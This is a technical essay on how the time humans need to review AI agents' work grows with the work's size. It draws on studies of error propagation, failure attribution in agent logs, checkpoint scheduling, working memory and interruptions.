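Size is the main rival explanation for results of this kind. A longer class tends to have more partners and more bugs simply because it contains more code. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001), in *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics*, examined a telecommunications framework with 174 classes. CBO and several other metrics were associated with bugs, but the associations were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for class size. They questioned earlier validations of such metrics because those had not controlled for size.

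Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, replied that size isn't a confounder, because a confounder must causally precede the metric. For instance, a class that uses ten others may be longer because it needs code to call them, and controlling for size would then remove part of the effect of coupling. But the same correlations can arise when a class is long and coupled to many others because it does too many jobs, and in that case controlling for size is right.

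Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, revisited the dispute using 23 systems and seven metrics. They repeatedly resampled the data to test for mediation, meaning that a metric is related to bugs through size. Results for most metrics varied from system to system. Size was consistently a mediator only for CBO, which measures coupling most directly, so the dispute matters most for that metric. They recommend testing for the effect in each dataset instead of assuming it.

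The question for review time is what dependence adds, so the useful comparison is at equal size, whichever causal explanation is right. Sturtevant still found an association between core files and bug fixes after adjusting for file length, so size alone probably doesn't explain it. However, his model represents length by a single term, and if that term doesn't match the true relationship between length and bug fixes, his figures for core files could still include some of the effect of size.

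### Dependencies that leave no link

Sturtevant's tool added a link when code in one file called a function in another, when a class built on another class, or when code used a data type that another file defined. Suppose one function in the meter program adds up each household's use by day, and another applies a cheaper rate at night. The first assumes that the meters record local time, and the second assumes universal time. Neither calls the other, and both treat the time as a plain number, so the tool would find no link between them. Each can be correct on its own assumption, but the bills will be wrong. If someone later fixes both functions in one change, the project history will link them, but too late to help the original reviewer.

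The choice of unit can also hide links. Iron Bridge's files averaged about 550 lines, and the count missed any dependency between two functions in the same file. If an agent moved all twelve functions of the web into one file, the number of links between files would fall to zero, but a reviewer would still have to check the same things.

Work by an AI agent also includes steps that aren't code, such as running a search or choosing which result to trust. A record of the agent's actions could show some of the dependencies between these steps. If the agent wrote a file in its fifth action and read it in its thirtieth, the thirtieth may depend on the fifth. But the language model that chooses each action often has much of the earlier record in its input, and anything there could have influenced the choice. Counting only dependencies through files would miss these influences, while counting everything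 in the input would make the steps in almost any record appear to depend on many earlier ones.

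## How an early error spreads, and what tracing and re-checking cost

The review times worked out so far mostly assume that the reviewer finds no errors. When there is an error, the reviewer also has to trace it back through earlier steps to where it began, then re-check the steps that relied on it. How fast this extra work grows depends mainly on how soon the reviewer notices the error and how many steps the correction affects.

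### Errors that start in a step and errors that pass through it

When the meter program's second function writes a zero instead of a blank, the household's total comes out too low. The third function's output is also wrong, even though its code is correct.

*Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of how language models handle multi-step problems, separates these cases. A step has a *local error* if its inputs are right but its computation is wrong, like the second function. It has a *propagation error* if its computation is right but at least one input is wrong, like the third function. It has a *restoration error* if its computation is wrong but still gives the right value, for instance because two mistakes cancel out.

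Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from their training, 82.3% of their correct answers had at least one error in the working. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest, but a reviewer still has to look in a different place for each type of error. A reviewer can find a local error by reading the step by itself, but has to check the step's inputs as well to find a propagation error. Testing the output does not reveal a restoration error.

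Restoration errors can also cause trouble when somebody makes a correction. Suppose the fifth function wrongly divides by 1,000 and the ninth wrongly multiplies by 1,000. The totals are right, but if somebody corrects only the fifth function, they become a thousand times too large. So a reviewer can't skip the later steps after a correction, even if the final output was right before it.

### Tracing back and re-checking forward

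A step's *ancestors* are all the steps it relies on, directly or indirectly, and its *descendants* are all the steps that rely on it. If a chain of 1,000 functions gives a wrong result, the error could be in the last function or in any of its 999 ancestors.

A reviewer who can tell whether an intermediate result is right doesn't need to check every one. If a chain of 1,000 functions gives a wrong final output, they can start with the output of function 500. If that is right, a later function must contain a local error, and if it is wrong, they search the first 500 functions. Halving the range each time locates a faulty function in about ten checks, and doubling the length of the chain adds only one more. But the reviewer needs an independent source for what function 500 should have produced. Without one, they have to work it out from the beginning, going through the first 500 functions anyway.

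When steps have several inputs, the reviewer can check each direct input of the wrong step, move to one that is wrong, and repeat until they reach a step whose inputs are all correct. In the web of twelve functions, the last function alone has eleven inputs to check.

After the correction, the reviewer has to consider the corrected function's descendants. Propagation cost is more useful here than for a single reading. It is 54% for both the chain and the web of twelve functions, so a correction could affect 6.5 functions on average, including the corrected one.

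The re-checking may stop well before the last step that depends on the error. If the second function now leaves blanks as it should, the third function's code needs no second review, and running the program again will produce the right totals. An agent's record is harder to repair, because later actions may have been choices based on the wrong figures. If the agent saw a low total and decided not to investigate a faulty meter, running the code again won't reverse that decision, so the reviewer has to judge it again.

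### Finding the decisive error in agent logs

Several research groups have asked people and AI models to find the step where an agent's task went wrong. These studies provide the closest available evidence on how hard it is to trace errors in AI work, but the participants were told that the task had failed, and reviewers often don't know this when they start.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts marked the *decisive error* in each log, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log in total. They were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

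Part of the difficulty comes from the definition, which tests a step by supposing that the agent acted correctly there and that all later actions were also correct. Taken literally, this test will usually identify the first mistake of any kind, because a run with no mistakes after that point should succeed. The experts also judged how serious each mistake was, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective.

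Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step differently. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later another agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it. They label the missed check as the decisive step because the system could still have recovered until then. Someone repairing the work would also have to correct the invented fact. Across their 220 failures, the annotators' first independent labels had an agreement score of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent responsible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

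Marking every error takes longer than finding one. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) had annotators label 841 errors in 148 records. Labelling took about 30 minutes for a research task and 40 for a software task, and four rounds of verification raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. Reviewers changed about 5% of the entries they re-examined, but this is weak evidence of close agreement because they were checking existing labels instead of making their own, and most entries contained no error.

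The software records averaged about 33 entries and the research records about eight. The two groups also differed in their tasks, agents and entry lengths, so these averages can't show how labelling time scales with the number of entries. If nothing else had differed, labelling time would have grown with an exponent of only about 0.2. The annotators also didn't check information outside the records, such as whether a web page contained what the agent reported.

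AI models have been poor at the same search. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best method, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, identified the exact step in 14.2% of logs. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. The researchers left out many of the long logs from one system because they were too complex to annotate, so human search times are missing for those logs, where they would be most informative. Deshpande and colleagues also found that models did worse on longer records. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a combined measure of finding errors and classifying them correctly.

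Errors are easier to trace when the records include each step's input. Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent the full input and output of every step, and it identified the right step in 30.3% of failures. Without the inputs, accuracy fell to 19%. An output often doesn't show whether the step made the error or the error was already in its input. Letting the agent re-run parts of the task to test its suspicions raised accuracy only to 33.3%.

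In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize the decisive step from the words and character strings in each log entry. It found the exact step in 90.9% of logs with deliberately planted errors, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures collected by Chen and colleagues. The logs with planted errors were shorter, with about six entries each compared with 27, which makes guessing easier. Planted errors may also differ in wording from the text around them. For the same reasons, testing human reviewers on planted errors could make review look easier than it is.

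Newer models still often disagree about where a failure began. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the root cause of each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766 (51%), two agreed on another 346, and people decided the remaining 384. The 51% measures only agreement, since all three models can give the same wrong answer.

An approximate answer might still save time. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods came within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of the logs from a hand-built system. In those logs, a reviewer could read eleven steps instead of a hundred, but wouldn't know in advance which logs they were. Training a better locator can also bring back the need for human work. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) says existing methods depend on either heavy computation or step-by-step error labels, and proposes learning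 from failed runs without such labels.

### Majumdar's theory of how errors spread

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes mathematically how errors build up while a language model writes. The model produces one *token* (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, and bases each new token on all the earlier ones, including any that are wrong.

Majumdar represents the links between tokens by a *dependency kernel*, a grid with one row and one column per token. The entry for tokens t and t′ is

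K(t, t′) = I(y_t ; y_t′ | all other tokens, prompt),

which is the mutual information between the two: how much knowing one helps to predict the other when the prompt and the rest of the text are already known. If two tokens are connected only through a third, the entry is zero. A kernel is *banded* if all entries are zero for tokens more than a fixed distance apart. It is *dense* if every pair of tokens has a link of at least some minimum strength. Majumdar expects code to be roughly banded and creative writing to be dense, so that an error in code stays near its origin while an early error in a poem can spoil the whole poem.

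The theory puts a ceiling on the chance that a text of L tokens is acceptable:

chance ≤ γ(L) × e^(−εL).

Here ε is the minimum chance of a new, unacceptable error at each token, and γ(L) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the further damage from earlier errors. By Proposition 6, γ(L) is at least e^(−c₁L) with a banded kernel and at most 2e^(−c₂L) with a dense kernel, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

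These limits don't show that errors spread further with a dense kernel. Both shrink exponentially with length, and the proposition doesn't require c₂ to be larger than c₁. If c₁ were 0.02 and c₂ were 0.01, a γ(L) of e^(−0.015L) would satisfy both limits. Majumdar's definitions also imply that γ(L) is at least e^(−L/2) for every kernel, so a dense kernel satisfies the banded limit too if c₁ is one half.

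The connection between the kernel and the errors is also an assumption. Proposition 6 supposes that links to tokens that are already wrong make a token more likely to fail, in proportion to the strength of those links. Even if that is true, an error can spread far when the band is narrow. In the chain of functions, which has the narrowest possible band, the second function's mistaken zero can affect the twelfth because each wrong output becomes the next function's input.

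Majumdar illustrates the two shapes with 32-token windows from five datasets of code, mathematics and prose. Each window holds only a few lines of code, so it can't show a dependency between functions hundreds of lines apart. The illustration also uses ordinary mutual information, which includes the indirect links that the kernel's definition excludes.

Proposition 7 adds a perfect checker that inspects the text from time to time and corrects any errors. If the checker never moves the text further from the target, γ(L) is at least as high as it would be without checking. This result is unsurprising, and it leaves open how often to check and how much checking would help. Majumdar's more useful, informal explanation is that an early error can make failure more likely at every later token, but checking limits this effect to the tokens before the next check.

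Majumdar argues that such checking works well for code because brackets and data types can be checked locally. The two meter functions that assume different time zones would still pass those checks. The theory also counts tokens, whereas a reviewer may judge a function of several hundred tokens as one step. Estimating review time from errors requires knowing how much the reviewer rereads after each correction.

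### How much a reviewer reads again

Suppose every 50th step in a chain contains an error. The reviewer notices each error on reaching it, and someone corrects it immediately. The amount of reading then depends on where the reviewer resumes.

| What the reviewer does after each correction | Steps read, n = 100 | Steps read, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes from the last accepted step | 100 | 1,000 |
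| Goes back over ten earlier steps, then resumes | 120 | 1,200 |
| Restarts from the beginning | 150 | 10,500 |

The reviewer who restarts reads 50 steps, then 100, then 150, up to n. The total is n²/100 + n/2, so a 1,000-step chain takes 70 times as much reading as a 100-step chain. At six minutes per step, the 1,000-step chain takes 100 hours if the reviewer resumes and 1,050 if they restart. With an error only every 500 steps, the restarting reviewer reads just 1,500 steps to review the 1,000-step chain, but the total still grows with the square of n in much longer chains.

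In this case, a reviewer who resumes after correcting step 50 is as thorough as one who restarts, and does less work. Step 49 doesn't rely on step 50, so the correction can't make it wrong, and the reviewer hasn't yet read anything that relies on step 50.

When errors are discovered late, the steps being re-checked do depend on the corrected one. Suppose the reviewer accepts every step on the first reading, and tests of the final result then reveal the errors one at a time, starting with the earliest. After correcting step 50, the reviewer re-checks the 950 steps after it. After correcting step 100, they re-check 900, and so on. Including the first reading, the total is again 10,500 steps for the long chain and 150 for the short one, not counting the time to trace each error.

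If reviewers found all 20 errors before re-checking anything, they would need just one more complete reading, which would bring the total to only 2,000 steps. But an early error can hide later ones. If the second function turns every blank into a zero, the results won't show that the third function fills blanks incorrectly.

The other remedy is to find errors soon after they occur. If the reviewer always notices an error within 20 steps, each correction requires re-checking at most 20 steps, and the total stays linear. Checkpoints at fixed intervals, as in Liang's model, have this effect if the review at each checkpoint finds the errors made since the last one.

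### When corrections go round in loops

In a chain, a correction can affect only later steps, but some work contains loops, so a correction can also affect earlier ones. For example, the function that estimates missing readings might use each household's typical bill, while the function that calculates bills uses the estimated readings. Correcting either function changes the input to the other, which may then need correcting too.

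Smith and Eppinger (1997), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, modelled such loops with a *work transformation matrix*. Each entry gives the share of one part's work that people must redo after a round of work on another part. Redoing that work causes more rework in the next round, and so on. The matrix's largest eigenvalue determines how the amount of work changes from round to round in the long run. If it is below 1, the total work is finite.

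Suppose each part takes one unit of work, and work on any part means redoing 4% of every other part. With 11 parts, the first round takes 11 units. Each part is affected by ten others, so the next round takes 40% as much work, or 4.4 units, and the one after that 1.76. For n parts, the total is

total work = n / (1 − 0.04(n − 1)).

This gives about 18 units of work for 11 parts and 105 for 21. With 26 parts, each round creates as much work as it completes, so the work never ends. The growth has no fixed scaling exponent. The local exponent is about 2.7 between 11 and 21 parts, and it keeps rising as the number of parts approaches 26.

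The 4% is invented, and the result depends on each link staying equally strong as more parts join. If a part affected only four others by 4% each, the total would be n/0.84, which is linear. The total can also be linear even if every part affects every other, provided the links weaken as the number of parts grows. If they weakened so that each part always had 40% of its work to redo, the total would be n/0.6. Majumdar's dense kernel allows this weakening, since its minimum link strength is inversely proportional to the length of the text.

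The direction of the links matters too. If 26 parts have 4% links that run only from earlier parts to later ones, the work always ends. Starting all the parts together would take about 44 units. Doing them one at a time, in order, would take 26, because no part would have to change after others had used it.

These totals measure the work of making corrections. Review time grows in the same way if somebody has to review everything that changes. A team facing endless rework would probably stop changing one part and make the others fit it, which removes some of the links that form the loops.

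### Where to place checkpoints

A reviewer who can stop an agent only a few times has to decide when to do so. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) consider an agent that builds something in T stages and a person who reviews the work after K of them. At each review, the person looks at the whole draft so far, and the agent revises it. The best schedule minimizes the sum of the remaining mismatch between the result and what the person wants and the effort of reviewing.

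The model makes five assumptions:

- What the person wants from later stages doesn't depend on the agent's unreviewed drafts.
- The expected error in a new stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
- Review reduces that error to a fixed fraction of its previous size.
- The expected error rises with each stage since the last review.
- A later review takes more effort than an earlier one.

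Luo and Ding prove that, in their model, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or get longer as the work proceeds. If the effort of reviewing rises steeply enough, one of the K reviews should immediately follow each of the first K stages. In one example with ten stages and three reviews, the best times are after stages 1, 4 and 9.

Reviews come early in the model because a later review involves reading a longer draft. Early errors don't spread further than late ones, since only the time since the last review matters. When Luo and Ding leave out the effort of review, the best gaps between reviews are almost equal. The person in their model resembles the reviewer who restarts from the beginning. Reviewing a 1,000-stage task after every 50 stages would again mean reading 10,500 stages. In the model, reviewing a stage several times reduces its error no more than reviewing it once.

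If the person read only the stages added since the previous review, the total reading would depend only on how far the final review reached. Equal gaps between reviews would then be best again, wherever the final review fell.

Luo and Ding tested five schedules, plus one with no review, on two tasks with ten stages each. In one, an agent wrote the related-work section for each of 40 research papers. In the other, it built ten web pages. Language models reviewed the work and scored the results from 1 to 10, so neither test measured a person's time. Luo and Ding measured the amount of reading as the number of tokens reviewed in the writing task and as the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews occurred in the web task.

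| Reviews after stages | Writing: tokens read | Writing: quality | Web pages: cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

In the writing task, any three reviews improved quality by about one point, and the differences between schedules were no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The main effect of reviewing late was more reading. Differences were larger in the web task, where reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored best. But four of the five schedules already had gaps that stayed the same or grew, counting the gap before the first review. The fifth had no reviews until stage 7, then one at each of three consecutive stages. These tests are therefore evidence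 against very late reviews, but they barely compare growing gaps with moderately shrinking ones.

The schedules also leave some work unchecked. With reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, nobody checks the last four stages. That may be enough to steer an agent towards what someone wants, but a review to a fixed standard of thoroughness has to cover the final stages too, so Luo and Ding suggest placing the last review at the end.

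Stage numbers also don't show which steps depend on which. If eleven functions rely on one configuration file, a reviewer who checks the file before the agent writes any of them reads one step and could avoid re-checking eleven. If the agent instead writes eleven unrelated unit conversions, an error in the first doesn't affect the others, so an early checkpoint saves no re-checking unless the agent would otherwise repeat the mistake.

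## Working memory and the time spent rebuilding context

Reviewers also reread earlier steps when nothing is wrong with them, because they have forgotten what those steps established. How fast the time spent *rebuilding context* grows depends on how much a reviewer can keep in mind and how far back they must go for the rest.

### How much a person can hold in mind

*Working memory* is the small store that holds the items a person is reasoning about at one moment. Psychologists measure it in *chunks*, items that the person treats as single units. The letters U, S and B are three chunks for someone who doesn't know the abbreviation and one for someone who does.

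The best-known estimate of working memory capacity, about seven chunks, comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. According to Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Miller meant it as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan draws on many kinds of experiment to argue that the real limit is three to five chunks. People can hold more when the task lets them, for example by repeating a phone number under their breath, but that is hard to do while working out whether a function is correct. *The Magical Mystery Four* distinguishes this use of repetition, which varies with the task, from a more constant central store of three to five meaningful items in young adults.

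A reviewer also has to work out how the items combine. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested how many variables people can relate at once by asking them to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a cheap night rate for electricity might cut bills more in winter than in summer. In a three-way interaction, that seasonal difference also depends on a third variable, such as whether the household has electric heating. People have to consider the variables together, because splitting the problem into smaller ones loses the interaction. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most a person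 can process at once.

A function can have many dependencies without coming near the limit of a reviewer's working memory. If it relies on eight other functions and each returns one number in a stated unit, the reviewer can check them one at a time. A function that is correct only for certain combinations of five settings is harder to judge, although it has fewer dependencies. The reviewer can list the combinations on paper, but that takes time.

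Overloaded people don't always take that time. In a University of Queensland (2005) news release about the study, Halford warns that a worker may simplify the task by leaving some aspects out, and so make the wrong decision. A reviewer who did this would miss more errors without spending more time.

### Tracing programs by hand

In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021), Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan report four experiments on how people work out what a program will print. They recruited participants online, tested them on basic Python and told them not to take notes. In one experiment, 15 people saw ten statements such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then tried to recall all ten values. They recalled about seven on average, which is more than Cowan's limit, but they had no other task to do while remembering them. Scores also varied widely, with five of the 15 people averaging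 nine or better.

In another experiment, 14 people worked through 11-line programs one line at a time, without being able to look back. Each line after the second added or subtracted the values of earlier variables. A trial ended at the first wrong answer, on average around line 8. Of the 101 wrong answers, 53 could have come from mixing up two variables. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 2, someone who answers 1 for x − b has probably used t instead of b. The researchers counted the other 48 as miscalculations. The median mix-up happened at line 7 and the median miscalculation between lines 3 and 4. Part of that gap could come from how the researchers sorted the errors, since a random wrong answer is more likely to match some mix-up when there are more variables.

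Confusing two values is worse for a reviewer than forgetting one. A reviewer who knows they have forgotten a value can take the time to go back for it, but one who has confused two values has no reason to go back. The review then takes no longer, but it may reach the wrong verdict.

In the other two experiments, people could look back, and Crichton and colleagues counted how often they did. In one, the screen blurred each line of a seven-line program unless the participant pointed at it. People started from the top in 45% of trials, and in the other 55% they started from the last line and looked up values as they needed them. Those who worked backwards returned to each line 1.37 more times on average. Reviewers also work backwards when they trace an error, so they may have to re-read more than they did on the way forward. But the participants chose their own direction, and people who remember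 less might prefer to look things up. In the other experiment, which put each operation in a separate function and showed one function at a time, direction made no significant difference.

The distance between the line that set a variable and the line that used it didn't significantly affect the number of returns either. In a seven-line program, though, that distance is never more than a few lines.

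### Searching for something no longer in mind

Research on reading explains why distance could matter in longer work. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) treats a text as a list of *propositions*, or simple statements. The reader takes in several at a time and carries only a few forward in a short-term buffer. If a new statement mentions something in the buffer, the reader connects the two with little effort. If it doesn't, the reader has to search everything they have read so far, in memory or on the page. If that fails, they have to infer the missing link.

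Suppose a comment in function 40 says that it uses "the corrected dates", and functions 37 to 39 don't involve dates. The reviewer may remember that an earlier function corrected them, or may have to search for that function. In Kintsch and van Dijk's model, each search or inference interrupts reading and makes the text harder. A reader who skips these steps reads faster but understands the text as disconnected pieces and does worse on later questions. Kintsch and van Dijk therefore argue that researchers have to measure reading time and comprehension together. For the same reason, review time has to be measured against a fixed standard of thoroughness.

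Their model doesn't give the time per search, but it helps to work out how search time would grow. If every step required a search through all earlier steps, at one second per earlier step, the searches would take 83 minutes in total for 100 steps and 139 hours for 1,000. If the reviewer could go straight to the right place, each search would take about the same time regardless of the length of the work, so total search time would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Code editors make this possible for anything with a name, for example by jumping from a function's name to its definition. They can't help a reviewer who wonders whether some earlier function assumed local time, because the assumption has no name to look up.

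Kintsch and van Dijk suggest that good readers keep in memory the most recent statements and those with the most connections to the rest of the text. If so, a reviewer will probably remember a configuration file that eleven functions rely on, because it keeps coming up, but is more likely to forget something that function 3 establishes and only function 90 uses.

### Memory span and errors spread over several places

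A *delocalized defect* is an error that a reviewer can find, or find easily, only by combining knowledge of several separate parts. For example, a line of code may pass two values to a function in the wrong order. The line looks correct until the reviewer compares it with the function's definition, which may be in another file.

If working memory limits review, people with more of it should find more of these errors. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, tested this with 50 participants, mostly professional developers. Each reviewed one small and two large changes to jEdit, a text editor that none of them had worked on. The small change showed 31 lines of new code and contained three defects, one delocalized. One large change showed 490 lines and contained nine defects, two delocalized; the other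 showed 233 lines of more intricate code and contained ten defects, three delocalized. The researchers had planted most of the defects. Participants had no time limit, and half the group reviewed the two large changes in the opposite order.

| | Small change | First large change | Second large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.5 min | 30.0 min | 20.7 min |
| Defects found | 1.76 of 3 | 3.68 of 9 or 10 | 2.98 of 9 or 10 |
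| Delocalized defects found | 0.76 of 1 | 0.66 of 2 or 3 | 0.68 of 2 or 3 |

On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large changes. Because the changes contained different defects, Baum and colleagues also compared detection rates for a single type, values passed in the wrong order. Reviewers found the one such defect in the small change 76% of the time. The 490-line change had two, and reviewers found each 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the defect and on whether they reviewed that change first or second.

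The 233-line change had 7.5 times as many lines as the small one and took 3.2 times as long to review, so review time grew as about the 0.57 power of the number of lines. But reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in the larger change, and the experiment doesn't show how long they would have needed to find 59% of them.

Afterwards, 45 participants took a memory span test, which asked them to remember letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects across the three reviews, which are defects that require combining parts to detect. The relation was modest (Kendall's τ = 0.24, p = 0.019), and many people with high scores found few of these defects. Scores had almost no correlation with the number of localized defects found (τ = −0.01). Kendall's τ compares participants in pairs, and is 1 if the person with the higher score always found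 more defects and about 0 if scores and finds are unrelated.

Review time correlated more strongly with finding delocalized defects (τ = 0.44). In Baum and colleagues' statistical model, one more point on the 50-point memory test was associated with finding about as many extra delocalized defects as four more minutes of reviewing. A reviewer might therefore be able to compensate for a smaller memory by spending more time, though the experiment can't establish this because the researchers didn't assign review times.

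It is also unclear whether overloaded memory caused the drop from 59% to 35%. If it did, the drop on the large changes should have been greater for people with low memory scores. Baum and colleagues looked for this difference and found nothing close to statistically significant. Reviewers may instead have put less effort into each line when there were more lines to read.

Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 24 dropped out during the first large change, 13 during the second, and five later. Those who left had less review practice on average and had done worse on the small change, so 35% probably overstates how well the whole group would have done. Fatigue also affected those who stayed, who spent 31% less time on their second large change than on their first and found 19% fewer defects. The drop was all in localized defects, which fell from about 3.0 to 2.3 per review. The experiment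 also compared orders for presenting the changed code, without a clear result.

### Re-deriving earlier states

In Baum's experiment, the reviewer could see all of the changed code at any time, but an agent's record may not show everything the reviewer needs. Suppose an agent changes a table of meter readings in 100 steps, and the record lists each change but not the resulting table. The final table is wrong, so the reviewer works backwards. To judge step 100, they need the table as it stood after step 99, so they take the original table and apply 99 changes. To judge step 99, they start again and apply 98. Working back through every step this way means applying 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 changes.

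If the record includes a copy of the table after every tenth step, the reviewer can start from the nearest earlier copy. Each stretch of ten steps then takes 45 re-derivations (9 + 8 + … + 1), and the whole record takes 450.

| Copies kept | Re-derivations, 100 steps | Re-derivations, 10,000 steps | Exponent for long work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,950 | 49,995,000 | 2 |
| Nine, evenly spaced | 450 | 4,995,000 | 2 |
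| One every √n steps | 450 | 495,000 | 1.5 |
| One every ten steps | 450 | 45,000 | 1 |

With 100 steps, the last three rows describe the same nine copies. In longer work, only copies at fixed intervals keep the growth linear. Keeping the number of copies at nine saves about 90% of the re-derivations at either length, but the total still grows with the square of the number of steps.

A written summary can replace a full copy if it contains everything the later steps rely on. If it gives the readings but leaves out the time zone, the reviewer may have to go back to the beginning. But when each summary lists everything established so far, both the number of summaries and their length grow with the amount of work, so the time to read them all grows with the square of that amount.

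### Pebble games

Computer scientists study this tradeoff between memory and time with *pebble games* on a dependency graph. A pebble on a step means that the step's result is in memory. The player can place a pebble on a step only when every step it directly relies on has one, and can remove a pebble at any time. The largest number of pebbles on the graph at once represents the memory used, and the number of placements represents the time taken.

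Two pebbles are enough to go forward through a chain of any length, because each step needs only the one before it. Going backwards through the table's history with two pebbles takes the full 4,950 placements. With eleven pebbles, the player can go forward to step 90, leaving a pebble on every tenth step, and then work backwards from each of these in turn. The forward pass takes 90 placements and the backward pass takes 450, for a total of 540.

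The player can do better by reusing pebbles. In a chain of 1,024 steps, they can leave one at the halfway point, deal with the later half, then pick up the pebbles and use them on the earlier half. They handle each half the same way, splitting it again until single steps remain. This takes 5,120 placements, compared with 523,776 for someone who restarts from the beginning each time, and requires only about ten pebbles at once. Doubling the length multiplies the placements by 2.2, so growth is only slightly faster than linear. A reviewer who can erase and rewrite a few notes can therefore do nearly as well as one with a note every ten steps.

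Other graphs need more pebbles, even if the player has unlimited time to re-derive results. If results combine in pairs, like the matches in a knockout tournament, seven steps need four pebbles, 15 need five and 1,023 need eleven.

It would be tempting to give the player four pebbles, after Cowan's limit, and read off the review time. But people differ from the player in ways that change the answer:

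- A pebble stays on its step until the player removes it, whereas people forget without choosing to and, as Crichton and colleagues found, confuse one value with another.
- Every pebble holds exactly one result, but a chunk can hold a single digit or a whole familiar procedure.
- Re-deriving a result takes one placement every time, while a person probably works faster the second time.
- People can write things down. A reviewer with a notebook has far more than four places to keep results, though using them takes longer.
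- The player has to re-derive a missing result before going on. A reviewer can guess, or skip the check.

### Interruptions

Interruptions can also make a reviewer lose context, even when the work fits in memory. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, they have to put down whatever they are assembling, and it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he loses all his work on that watch. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

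If p is the chance of an interruption while adding any one part, an assembly of k parts takes on average

((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

steps. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, derives an equivalent formula. Adding the last part successfully takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and before each attempt the watchmaker has to rebuild all the earlier parts. The same is true of the part before that, and so on down to the first.

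With p = 0.01, an assembly of ten parts takes 10.6 steps, one of 100 takes 173, and one of 1,000 takes 2,316,257. Hora's 111 ten-part assemblies take 1,174 steps in total, so Tempus takes about 1,973 times as long to finish a watch.

Simon's answer was about 4,000. He multiplied three ratios, comparing how many assemblies each watchmaker has to complete, how often each completes one without interruption, and how much work each loses per interruption. Saltzer explains that loss per interruption is the wrong quantity. Hora loses about five parts' work when interrupted, so Simon's product in effect counts five steps for every attempt. But about nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and those take the full ten steps. The average attempt takes 9.6 steps, nearly twice Simon's figure, so his ratio is nearly twice as high as it should be.

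Tempus's time grows exponentially with the number of parts, which is faster than any power law. It also grows faster than the time of the reviewer who restarts from the beginning after each correction, because that reviewer doesn't encounter a corrected error again, while Tempus can be interrupted during every attempt to rebuild. Hora's time grows linearly as long as the groups stay the same size.

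In practice, reviewers seldom lose all their context. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers. Programmers started coding within a minute in only 10% of sessions, and started without first looking at other parts of the program in only 7%. *Programmer, Interrupted*, a Game Developer article on a slightly larger version of the same data, says that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after an interruption. These delays are only a rough guide to reviewing, because they concern writing code and may include time spent deciding what to do next.

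The effect of rebuilding context on scaling depends on whether each delay gets longer as the work does. At six minutes per function, reviewing the chain of 1,000 functions takes about 100 hours. If the reviewer works in two-hour sittings and needs 15 minutes to get back into the work each time, 49 resumptions add about 12 hours. A ten-hour review would need four resumptions, adding one hour. Total review time therefore grows almost linearly. A review that fits in one sitting needs no resumptions, so comparing very short reviews with long ones would make the growth look slightly faster than it is.

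Suppose instead that the reviewer starts each sitting by skimming everything reviewed so far, at ten times the original speed. This adds two hours to the ten-hour review and 245 hours to the 100-hour review. Timing how long reviewers take to resume at different points in a long review would show which case is closer to practice, but the programming data only give typical delays. Notes could also help reviewers resume. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes when resuming work.

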